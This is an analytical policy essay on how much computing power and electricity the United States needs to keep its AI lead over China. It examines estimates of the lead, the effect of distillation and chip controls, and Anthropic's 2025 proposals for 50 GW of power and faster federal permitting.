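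In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly while still holding that democracies must stay ahead, so he does not equate leading with growing as fast as possible. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that he accepts that the size of the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. On his account, a country with a comfortable lead can restrain its labs. President Trump opposed slowing at all, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's argument gives the United States a reason to want at least one strong American lab, but it does not establish how many labs there should be, how large they should grow or how many data centers each should have.

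## How much lead extra computing power buys

In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that American AI models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He said they could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) gives no method for either figure, although Chhabra called six to nine months "kind of an average". New data centers are supposed to protect or lengthen this lead, so the security case for them depends on how many months a given amount of compute adds.

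### Measuring the lead

People usually measure the lead backwards, by asking how long ago American models were as good as China's best model is today. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach the present American level, which is a forecast and much less certain. The backward measure is also imprecise, because labs release models every few weeks or months and a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. The answer therefore depends partly on which American release the researcher counts from.

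The most thorough measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmark scores into one index of capability. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch counts from public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

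Most other estimates are close to Epoch's. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months. Moonshot claims its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire said in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

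Single model releases prompt more dramatic claims about the gap. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after Kimi K3's release. K3 ranked third in the world on one index that July, but by mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). More recently, after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might be widening to nine months. None of these swings is large compared with Epoch's range, and a policy that takes years to carry out should not depend on any of them.

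### The compute ratio

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much of America's lead comes from compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the finding that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put America about 13 months ahead. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments to estimate that distillation halves this lead to about 6.5 months. That is close to the gap Epoch measures, which gives the method some support, though ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce.

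IFP gives different figures in its own report on automating AI research. It puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and estimates that countering distillation could add roughly seven more. The seven-month figure comes from "a US industry estimate", so it is not independent of the companies that want the government to act against distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The estimates agree fairly well, but they may share sources.

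Some estimates of America's lead are much larger because they count different things. IFP puts America 50 to 100 times ahead in *producing* AI computing power. Anthropic's May 2026 paper says Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those are ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1, before counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic takes these figures from an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps, so they reflect plans rather than deliveries. It also cites "one study" that estimates America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened access. The paper's text names neither the analysis nor the study. The 11-fold figure is hard to reconcile with IFP's estimates, since IFP already counts a tenfold advantage and expects well over a hundredfold under tighter rules on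 chips and chipmaking equipment.

The ratio falls from at least 50 in production to 10 or 16 in access because Chinese companies use so many American chips. They buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits. They smuggle others and rent the largest share. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. It says American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

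### A simplified calculation

Suppose that the compute behind the best models doubles at regular intervals. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is then four doublings behind, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and its lag is the time the leader took to make those four doublings. The lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. If a ratio of 16 to 1 gives 13 months, then, leaving distillation aside:

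lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Each doubling of the computing power ratio adds 3.25 months to the lead. If distillation always halves the lead, a doubling adds only about 1.6 months. The table applies this to three policies, starting from a ratio of 16 to 1 and a lead of 6.5 months.

| Change | American models arrive | Chinese models arrive | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
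| Double American compute | 3.25 months sooner | 1.6 months sooner | 8.1 months |
| Halve Chinese compute | No change | 1.6 months later | 8.1 months |
| End distillation | No change | 6.5 months later | 13 months |

Doubling American compute lengthens the lead over China by as much as halving Chinese compute. Ending distillation would add 6.5 months to the lead. To gain the same 6.5 months by building data centers, the United States would have to double its compute four times, to 16 times the present level.

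That comparison assumes that distillation cuts the American lead by a fixed share. If it instead cuts the lead by a fixed number of months, doubling American compute adds the full 3.25 months, and ending distillation adds only as much as two doublings. 80,000 Hours makes the second assumption when it compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth, but under both, ending distillation adds more to the lead than doubling American compute.

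The number of months of lead gained per doubling of computing power is also uncertain. IFP's report implies about 4.5 months, since it estimates that a 10-to-1 advantage would give America a 15-month lead without distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At 7.2 months, doubling American compute would be a substantial gain, although if distillation halves the lead, it would halve that gain too.

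### Where the calculation may fail

The biggest doubt is about distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls its benefits "very jagged", meaning a lab can gain a great deal in a skill it has not learned to train for and much less elsewhere. A single number for all of AI hides this variation. In ChinaTalk's view, China has gained most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, because a customer can see every action the American model takes even when the lab hides the model's reasoning. Agentic coding may also be the most important skill, since AI research is largely software work.

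People who build models disagree about how much a lab can gain by copying. A developer at the American company Zyphra says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the major gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chan likewise told Congress that distillation can improve models only "to a limited extent" and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. However, the Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Distillation can therefore greatly improve a small model, but a lab trying to match the frontier needs far more data and may not gain as much.

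Anthropic notes that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. Cutting China's supply could push some labs below that minimum, which doubling America's supply could not do, so the equal effects in the table probably understate the value of denying China compute. Better American models also give Chinese labs better outputs to distill. The Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who goes faster when the boat does but never overtakes it.

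A given ratio of computing power amounts to fewer months of lead when the field advances faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024. At that pace, the same difference in ability corresponds to about half as many months, so China can appear to be catching up even when the difference has not narrowed.

The calculation also leaves out ideas that spread between labs. Labs with less compute find it harder to run experiments, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, but they can learn methods others have discovered. ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains from being behind the leader, including published research, stolen secrets and training materials that cost far less a few months after American labs first buy them. Most of these advantages would remain if distillation ended.

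A better test of the calculation may come soon. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold and the calculation is right, the lead should grow towards 13 months. But the US government restricted chip rentals at about the same time, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips. A longer lead might therefore come from either the defences or the restrictions.

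### Denying chips and building at home

A government can adopt chip controls without building new data centers, or the reverse, though advocates often present them as two parts of one plan to stay ahead. As the table shows, building data centers brings powerful AI sooner in America, and somewhat sooner in China too if Chinese labs keep distilling. Chip controls delay it in China without changing the American date. Anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare for powerful AI therefore has a reason to prefer chip controls, even where both policies add the same number of months to the lead.

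Denying China chips can also change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power more than building American data centers does. If American chips supplied two-thirds of China's computing power and Washington cut them all off, China would keep a third of what it had, and the United States would have to triple its own computing power to change the ratio by as much. Complete enforcement is unrealistic, but there is some evidence that partial enforcement works. After Malaysia, under threat of American restrictions, began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours.

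The two policies overlap, because successful chip controls somewhat increase the demand for data centers at home. While chips are scarce, one that a Chinese company cannot buy goes to someone else, usually an American customer, who then needs a building and a power connection for it. IFP cites this shift of chips to other customers as an argument for tighter controls, which Nvidia opposes. Curbs on renting chips work differently, because they free chips that are already running. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centers after the curbs, and other customers could use it without any new American power plants.

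### Reasons to build anyway

A country also has to build to keep its lead. If China doubles its compute and America does not, the lead shrinks by 1.6 months, the same amount that an American doubling would have added. How much America has to build depends on how fast China's supply grows, which in turn depends on chip controls. Anthropic's figures for Huawei suggest slow growth relative to Nvidia.

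Labs also need compute for inference, which means running their models for users. CFR argues that the low price of DeepSeek's V4 model is irrelevant if the company lacks the compute to serve large numbers of customers. Demand exceeds supply in America too, where Amazon has said it will not have enough computing power for its cloud customers this year or next. Customer demand is the best-documented reason to build data centers, and the one that least needs a security argument, because customers pay for the capacity they use.

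According to Astral Codex Ten, China accepts that its models will trail by a year or two and aims to win by putting them into factories, drones and weapons sooner. If that plan works, the amount of AI a country can run (its inference capacity) will matter more than a few months' lead in its best model, and more data centers would help. However, Ding's evidence of China's slow adoption casts doubt on the plan.

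Anthropic's most ambitious argument is that the gains from research compute compound, because each improvement helps a lab make the next. A doubling today would then be worth more than the simple calculation suggests, and its value would grow. The evidence is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking shows capabilities rising faster since its Mythos models, but Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. If Anthropic is right, the worry about timing is also stronger, because the same process that extends the lead would bring powerful AI much sooner.

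### Chips or electricity

New power plants add to the lead only if electricity is what limits American compute. A lab that is waiting for chips can't use an extra gigawatt, and extra chips go unused until there is a grid connection to power them.

Chips, rather than electricity, clearly limit China's computing power. IFP notes that China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, after the two were level in 2010. In 2025 China also added over 430 GW of wind and solar capacity. Anthropic lists cheap and abundant energy among the strengths of Chinese labs, whose executives name chips as their chief constraint. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. Memory is a particular weakness. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend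 on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

It is less clear whether chips or electricity is the limit in the United States. 80,000 Hours and IFP both describe chips as scarce in 2026. Amazon's shortage of computing power could come from too few chips, too little electricity or both. The case for electricity as the limit rests mainly on forecasts for the end of the decade. The Electric Power Research Institute, which IFP cites, expects data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent in 2024, and thinks a single training run could then need 4 to 14 GW. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so they will come too late if the government waits until the shortage is obvious.

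This is a good reason to start work on the grid now, but it doesn't show how much capacity the country needs. The high end of the forecast for data centers alone is almost twice the low end, and any target, such as Anthropic's proposed 50 GW by 2028, depends on manufacturers delivering enough chips to fill it. China's surplus of electricity gives it little advantage in AI as long as it is short of chips. If Washington sold it the chips, that would change, and a power shortage in America would reduce the American lead much more than it would today.

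## What Anthropic asked the government to do

Anthropic made its requests about electricity in two documents in 2025. In March, it responded to the White House science office's call for ideas for the planned AI Action Plan by proposing a national target and some general steps. In July, it published *Build AI in America*, which named the laws that federal agencies could use to speed up construction, including some that could force a utility to connect a data center.

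### The target

In its March submission, Anthropic (2025) predicted that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 and asked the government to treat it as a "critical national asset". Besides electric power, the company wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, tighter chip controls, better security at AI labs, more use of AI in government and closer tracking of AI's economic effects.

Anthropic projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about 5 GW. It expected several American developers to need that much, so the country would have to add tens of gigawatts within three years to keep its competitive edge, and more for inference. Anthropic therefore suggested a national target of 50 additional GW for the AI industry by 2027. That is at least four times New York City's peak demand, so Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength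 to secure American AI dominance*, understated it by describing it as enough to run a large city.

The deadline would have been very hard to meet. The United States added roughly 40 GW of generating capacity for all uses in 2024. At that pace, it would have added a little over 110 GW between the submission and the end of 2027, and the AI industry would have needed almost half of that.

In March, Anthropic proposed mild steps. Agencies would speed up permits and approvals for transmission lines, put existing federal funds into energy projects and look for federal property that could hold power plants and data centers. They would also work with state and local governments to reduce permitting burdens. Anthropic listed these requests under American prosperity and put model testing, chip controls and lab security under national security. By July it was calling construction in the United States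 "a national security and economic imperative", and its legal proposals were much stronger.

| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to train one model | 5 GW in 2027 | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 |
| Power for American AI | 50 GW more by 2027 | At least 50 GW in total by 2028 |
| State and local permits | Work with states to reduce them | Avoid them by building on federal land |
| Utilities slow to connect a site | No proposal | Compulsion as a last resort |

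The change from 50 additional GW to 50 GW in total makes little difference, because American AI had only about 5 GW in 2025, according to an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI reported in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

### Building at home or abroad

One of Anthropic's security arguments for American power plants applies regardless of the size of the lead over China. In March it warned that developers who could not get enough power at home might have to move operations overseas or postpone important research. It wrote that some authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies with cheap and abundant energy, and cited articles about the Middle East. A lab that trained or stored its models in such a country would risk theft, and the host government could disrupt the data centers or use them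 to pressure the company. Amodei later included such countries in his ranking of threats.

The danger of hosting AI models in authoritarian countries is a good reason to keep the best models out of those countries, but a weaker reason to build everything in the United States. A lab could also build in an allied democracy, where the same dangers are much smaller. The US government can block a move to an authoritarian country by withholding chips, so it does not have to match the Gulf states on electricity to prevent one. In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to require agreements with countries at high risk of chip smuggling before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. A lab that is short of power can also wait instead of accepting a dangerous host's offer. How much that delay would hurt the United States depends again on how far behind China is.

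### Where the 50 gigawatts came from

In July, Anthropic cited three outside forecasts for 2028:

- SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, expected AI computing equipment to need about 80 GW worldwide, including 56 GW in the United States. This left out cooling.
- RAND projected that AI could need 117 GW worldwide, by extending the trend in chip production.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, expected all American data centers, for AI and everything else, to need 74 to 132 GW.

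Anthropic added that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and concluded that the country must be ready to operate at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. It did not show its calculation, but a reader can roughly reconstruct it. Almost half of RAND's total is a little over 50 GW. SemiAnalysis's American figure is higher than that, and so is the Berkeley range if AI accounts for at least two-thirds of its low end. Fifty gigawatts is a fairly cautious reading of these three forecasts, but such forecasts were changing quickly. A 2023 estimate that Anthropic also cites put worldwide AI demand in 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW.

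Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. Spread evenly over the year, that is an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. They assumed that data centers use half of their capacity on average, so they doubled the average draw to get the Berkeley figure of 74 to 132 GW. Anthropic wrote that data centers "will operate using" that much, which confuses the size of their connection with the power they draw.

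A national target for power plants should distinguish between the size of data centers' grid connections and the generating capacity they require. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which updated the forecast in June 2026, puts typical use of a data center's grid connection at around 50 percent, because owners keep so much in reserve for backup and maintenance. The report warns that the generating capacity a new data center requires does not necessarily equal the connection its owner requests. Fifty gigawatts of data centers could therefore need less than 50 GW of new plants, or more if most of the plants are solar farms that produce nothing at night.

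Anthropic's number has held up reasonably well as a forecast of what the industry would build. Smith and colleagues now expect data centers to use 464 terawatt-hours in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range. That would imply about 106 GW of capacity. They expect AI servers to account for 55 percent of consumption in 2030, and the same share in 2028 would give AI about 58 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI expected slower growth and said American AI capacity could pass 50 GW by 2030.

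### Five gigawatts for one model

Anthropic calculated its estimate of 20 to 25 GW for training more simply, by multiplying 5 GW for one model by four or five competing labs. In the announcement of the report, it added at least as much again for inference, for a total of 50 GW or more. Doubling the lower end of the training range would give only 40 GW.

This estimate depends on the 5 GW figure, which looks high for 2028. Anthropic reported that other leading developers and outside experts expected a site of that size between 2028 and 2030, and Anthropic used the earliest year in its own projection. According to S&P Global, EPRI put the largest training runs at 0.1 to 0.15 GW in 2025 and expected 1 to 2 GW by 2028. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND, whose worldwide total Anthropic used, as expecting training to take up to 1 GW at a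 single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. On EPRI's figures, five labs would need 5 to 10 GW for training in 2028, rather than 25 GW.

Past growth also supports the lower figures. To go from 0.15 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2028, the power used by the largest training run would have to more than triple every year. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* gives a historical rate of 2.2 times a year. The computing used in the largest runs has grown about twice as fast, but chips have become more efficient and labs have spread the work over more days. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported that the record capacity of a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3 times a year. At either rate, the largest run in 2028 would need less than 2 GW. Anthropic knows its own plans better than outsiders do, but it multiplied its own planned power use by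 the number of its competitors.

The estimated split between training and inference has changed too. Anthropic cited the first Berkeley report for the expectation that inference would use at least as much power as training, but that report projected that training would use 50 to 53 percent of AI servers' energy in 2028. Smith and colleagues have since revised their estimate, and now put training at about 35 percent of AI servers' power draw in 2024, falling to roughly 20 percent in 2030. If the share fell steadily, it would be 25 percent in 2028, or about 12 GW out of 50.

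That figure is rough because Smith and colleagues took the split from a market research firm and had no measurements to check it against, but it is close to the 5 to 10 GW that EPRI's estimates imply. If both are roughly right, about three-quarters of the 50 GW would run finished models for users. Anthropic's security argument is mostly about training the best models, and its strongest legal requests cover only the sites where labs train them.

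### From a forecast to a national need

Anthropic wrote in the report that the American AI sector is "on track to require" 50 GW, which is a prediction of what companies will want to use. In the announcement, it wrote that the sector "needs at least 50GW" to keep the country's global leadership, which is a claim about what the nation must have. Anthropic connects the two by claiming that the United States must keep pace with global AI growth to stay at the frontier.

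Much of that global growth is American, however. In SemiAnalysis's forecast, the United States accounts for 70 percent of the world total. By this reasoning, if American companies planned smaller data centers, the world total would fall and the country would need to build less to keep pace with it.

An estimate based on security would start with how much computing power Chinese labs are likely to have in 2028 and how long a lead the United States wants, then work out the electric power required. Anthropic gave neither number in July. By IFP's figures, doubling American compute adds roughly 1.6 to 3.25 months to the lead, so stopping at 25 GW instead of 50 would shorten the lead by about that much, or by less if most of the extra power went to inference. A government might decide that a few months justified the extra 25 GW, but it would have to compare the gain with the cost.

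The 20 to 25 GW for training also includes a separate giant site for each competing lab, although the country's lead depends only on the best model. A country with several strong labs is less vulnerable if one of them fails, and Anthropic says that competition can lead to innovation. But Anthropic does not explain why national security requires four or five labs at this scale.

Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagree about the exact estimates and that public forecasts vary widely. It called the coming demand a significant challenge "if these numbers are approximately right", a condition that the announcement omits.

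### China's 400 gigawatts

Anthropic supported its case for speed by noting that China brought more than 400 GW of new generating capacity online in 2024, while the United States added about a tenth as much. China's new capacity was largely solar and wind, and Anthropic's source for the figure is an article about record additions of both. The figures for both countries cover the whole economy, including factories, homes and railways as well as data centers, so China's total does not show how much capacity went to AI.

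The announcement misleadingly offers the 400 GW as evidence that China is "rapidly building energy infrastructure for AI." The report's only figure specifically about Chinese data centers is in the title of an article it cites, which says China had spent $6.1 billion on building them in two years. That is far less than large cloud companies spent in 2025 alone, although their money is private and the Chinese total is for a government program.

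Capacity figures also overstate how much steady power China gained, because solar and wind farms produce at full strength only part of the time. Anthropic says that frontier training needs continuous, reliable power. Slow growth in American capacity doesn't prove that the country can't build, because companies had little reason to add power plants while electricity demand grew, as Anthropic notes, by less than 1 percent a year on average for two decades.

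The comparison shows that China can build power plants much faster than the United States has recently, but Chinese labs are limited by chips rather than power.

Anthropic also wrote that China typically issues construction permits in three to six months, while environmental reviews and zoning in the United States take years. The Chinese figure comes from a law firm's checklist, according to which complex projects in major cities may take longer, so it is not a good comparison for the review of a huge American project. Anthropic attributed China's speed partly to looser standards but mainly to a political system that rewards officials for finishing favored projects, and it noted that many officials skirt environmental reviews. It said that the United States should not adopt this approach and that much of it would violate American values. Anthropic used China's speed to warn about delay in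 general, but the comparison did not identify which American rules were unnecessary.

### Federal land instead of zoning

Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a company that wanted one running in 2028 would need its permits by 2026. Anthropic argued that the executive branch could make this possible without new powers from Congress.

Its central proposal was for the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease sites in the western states to AI companies. Developers would build power plants nearby on land belonging to the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land there. A project on federal land does not need state or local land-use permits, and Anthropic wrote that it would also be insulated from other restrictions in state law. Companies could still choose private land. Anthropic called multiyear zoning one of the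 most common reasons that energy projects fail, citing a survey of wind and solar developers. That survey is evidence about power plants, but it is only weak evidence about data centers.

In exchange, a project on federal land must go through review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study its environmental effects before approving it. Anthropic described this as "swapping out" zoning for NEPA. It considered the trade highly advantageous for builders, because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power over a county's. Residents would lose some protection, because a zoning board can refuse a project that would harm the neighborhood, while NEPA only requires an agency to study the harm, not to prevent it.

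Anthropic also proposed several ways to shorten the NEPA review:

- Under a programmatic review, an agency studies the effects of data centers in general before it chooses a site, then reuses the findings.
- Through "tiering", an agency relies on earlier studies, such as BLM's 2024 review of solar power on more than 30 million acres.
- With a categorical exclusion, an agency decides in advance that a type of project has no significant effect and waives further review. Anthropic suggested that BLM borrow an Air Force exclusion for geothermal plants that resemble ones already found harmless.
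- Under a national-security exemption, agencies would review large AI training sites faster. Anthropic wanted this to be broader than the existing exception for emergencies.
- Congress could pass a narrow exemption from NEPA for AI data centers on federal sites. This was one of the few proposals that required a new law.

These proposals differ in how much scrutiny they would remove. A programmatic review or an earlier study can save agencies from answering the same question twice, provided that someone still checks what is unusual about the site. Anthropic described the national-security exemption as a faster review, but did not say which questions an agency could skip or who would decide that a project was important enough. The exemption by Congress would remove the most scrutiny, because a data center on federal land would already avoid local zoning review on the understanding that NEPA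 would apply, and this exemption would remove the NEPA review too.

Anthropic also suggested ways to handle the other environmental laws that would still apply. For the Endangered Species Act, it pointed to a national-security exemption available once agencies finish the required consultations. For the Clean Air Act, it suggested exploring both an existing exemption for federal contracts, loans and grants, and new policies that would let states include national-security exemptions in permits for large pollution sources. It found no exemption that clearly applied under the laws on wetlands and historic sites, so it recommended choosing locations that would not need lengthy permits, as well as ones with clean air and little effect on nearby communities.

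One request was that agencies assign their permitting staff to large AI projects first. That would speed up their reviews without dropping any part of them, though applicants with other kinds of projects would wait longer.

### Power lines and forced connections

A data center far from a power plant needs a transmission line, which state regulators normally have to approve. Anthropic called these approvals a major reason for delays. Companies built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014.

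To bypass state regulators, Anthropic proposed routing transmission lines only across federal land, or using Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which lets the Department of Energy join private developers in building and running lines. According to a 2016 legal analysis by the department, Congress did not give state regulators authority over its work in this role, so the department can approve such a line in their place. Section 1222 applies only in the parts of the West and Southwest that two federal power agencies serve, but Anthropic pointed to a similar power in the 2021 infrastructure law. It wanted the department to invite proposals publicly so that officials could check each line's effects on the public and its fit with regional plans. Anthropic added that with careful siting, the government could limit these powers to lines of several dozen miles within a single state.

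Utilities typically take four to six years to connect a new power plant, and Anthropic wanted to cut this to two or three. A lab could hardly avoid the grid by generating 5 GW on its own site, since even the largest American nuclear plants produce only 4 to 4.5 GW. Anthropic first suggested improvements that utilities could make themselves, such as automating their safety studies, reviewing projects in batches, and connecting customers sooner if they agree to use less power on days of peak demand. It also suggested letting projects critical to national security move up the queue, which would push other projects back.

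If all this failed, Anthropic saw the Defense Production Act as one way to force a grid connection. The act allows the president to put some orders for goods and services ahead of others when national defense requires it, and Anthropic argued that a grid connection counts as a service. To justify using the act, it called American leadership in AI "vital for the United States and its allies to maintain democratic countries' military advantages". It proposed using the act only for frontier training sites that needed a connection and could not get one any other way.

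Anthropic connects data centers to defense more directly here than anywhere else in the report, and the conditions are reasonably strict. But the argument depends heavily on the military claim, and nobody has shown that a lead of several months in AI produces a military advantage. The last condition might also be hard to meet, because another way exists if a utility offers an earlier connection to a data center that agrees to cut its use at peak times, as Anthropic recommends.

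The other option was Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows the energy secretary to order temporary connections in an emergency caused by "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy". The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days. Anthropic suggested only that the secretary explore whether the situation qualified. Demand that a company has forecast three years in advance does not seem sudden. Anthropic acknowledged that using either law to force a connection could be operationally and politically difficult.

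### Who pays if the forecast is wrong

Anthropic said developers should pay for the transmission lines that serve their data centers, rather than households or other electricity customers. It said this could be done through a federal agency that approves a line, since the agency can also decide who pays for it. Anthropic also argued that more power plants would help keep prices low.

However, some of its other proposals would leave the public with part of the risk. The Department of Energy would lend more to transmission developers from two credit lines, of $3.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The government would guarantee loans to manufacturers of transformers and circuit breakers, who hesitated to expand because AI's growing demand for power "might flag". It would also stockpile turbines and grid equipment by promising to buy them whenever prices fell below a set level.

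These measures could relieve shortages, since American manufacturers were taking about three years to deliver some components. They could also help the many buyers other than AI companies that need transformers. But the manufacturers' hesitation reflected doubt about the forecast. If demand fell well short of 50 GW, the proposed loan guarantees could leave taxpayers covering some of the manufacturers' losses, while the labs that had predicted the demand would owe nothing. At least for the guarantees, national leadership was an argument for moving commercial risk from companies to the public.

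The timetable in Anthropic's appendix was risky as well. Data centers and solar farms were to be ready by early 2028, but natural gas and geothermal plants only late that year, so a training site that opened on time would at first have depended on new solar power with batteries or on existing plants. The dates for gas plants also did not include the wait for turbines. Anthropic called the dates in the timetable targets, not forecasts.

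### No conditions on safety or security

None of the exemptions in the July report depends on how safe a lab's models are or how well it protects them from theft. A company could lease federal land, receive a faster environmental review and get priority for a grid connection without agreeing to any test of its models. The report's only cybersecurity requirements are for imported energy equipment. A company that received special treatment to build a site for frontier training could later use it to serve paying customers instead.

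The government had already written some conditions of this kind. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered federal land for frontier data centers and gave national security as a reason. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to include several requirements in the leases, to the extent they judged them consistent with the public interest.

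| Condition for using federal land | Executive Order 14141 | *Build AI in America* |
|---|---|---|
| New transmission lines | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Source of power | New clean power, matched to use hour by hour | Any source |
| Protection of models from theft | Must follow federal security standards | No requirement |
| Model testing | Must agree to joint evaluations with the government | No requirement |
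| Government use of the models | Must offer access at market rates or better | No requirement |
| Spare computing power | Must plan to offer it to small firms | No requirement |

Anthropic did not ask the government to keep these conditions. It may have assumed they would continue, since the order was still in force when it published its report. President Trump revoked the order two days later, on July 23, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The order had lasted about six months, too short a time to show whether its conditions would have deterred developers.

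The omission does not mean that Anthropic opposed such rules. In its March submission, it asked for government testing of models, new federal standards for physical and cyber security at AI data centers, and incentives for government suppliers to adopt better security. But it made those requests separately from its request for electric power, so the government could grant one without the others.

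Anthropic's own argument gives a strong reason to make model security a condition of special treatment for data centers. The company wrote in March that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly damage the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get what the restricted chips produce without needing the chips. If a site deserves special treatment because the country must stay ahead of China, the company using it should at least have to show that it can protect the model from theft.

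## Environmental review, local consent and electricity bills

On July 23, 2025, two days after Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, the White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, and President Trump signed an order to speed up data center permits. Much of the order resembled what Anthropic had proposed for federal land and environmental review. Many state and local governments have since made data centers harder to approve, and some have stopped approving them.

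### What Washington adopted

| Anthropic's request | Federal action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lease federal land to AI companies | Order tells the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer sites | Federal environmental review |
| Reuse or borrow exclusions from NEPA review | Agencies must list existing exclusions within ten days and work on new ones | Review of projects with significant effects |
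| Use a security exemption for endangered species after consultation | One consultation covers ten years of common construction work | The duty to consult |
| Explore exemptions from air-pollution rules | Environmental Protection Agency must ease rules on air, water and toxic substances | The laws behind the rules |
| Speed up grid connections, by compulsion as a last resort | Regulators tell six grid operators to justify or change their rules | State control over power plant sites and household rates |

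In a statement that day, Anthropic said many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its March submission. The proposals do overlap, but that doesn't show that Anthropic influenced government policy. *Build AI in America* came out too late to shape the order, and President Biden had offered federal land for data centers before Anthropic made either set of proposals.

The order is also broader than Anthropic's strongest requests, which covered only frontier training sites. It applies to any AI data center that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, for inference as well as training. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, lists AI data centers among technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". But a developer does not have to show that a project serves national security.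 A project can also qualify if it adds 100 megawatts of load, if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if a cabinet secretary designates it, so a site that runs office assistants can get the same treatment as one that trains models for the military.

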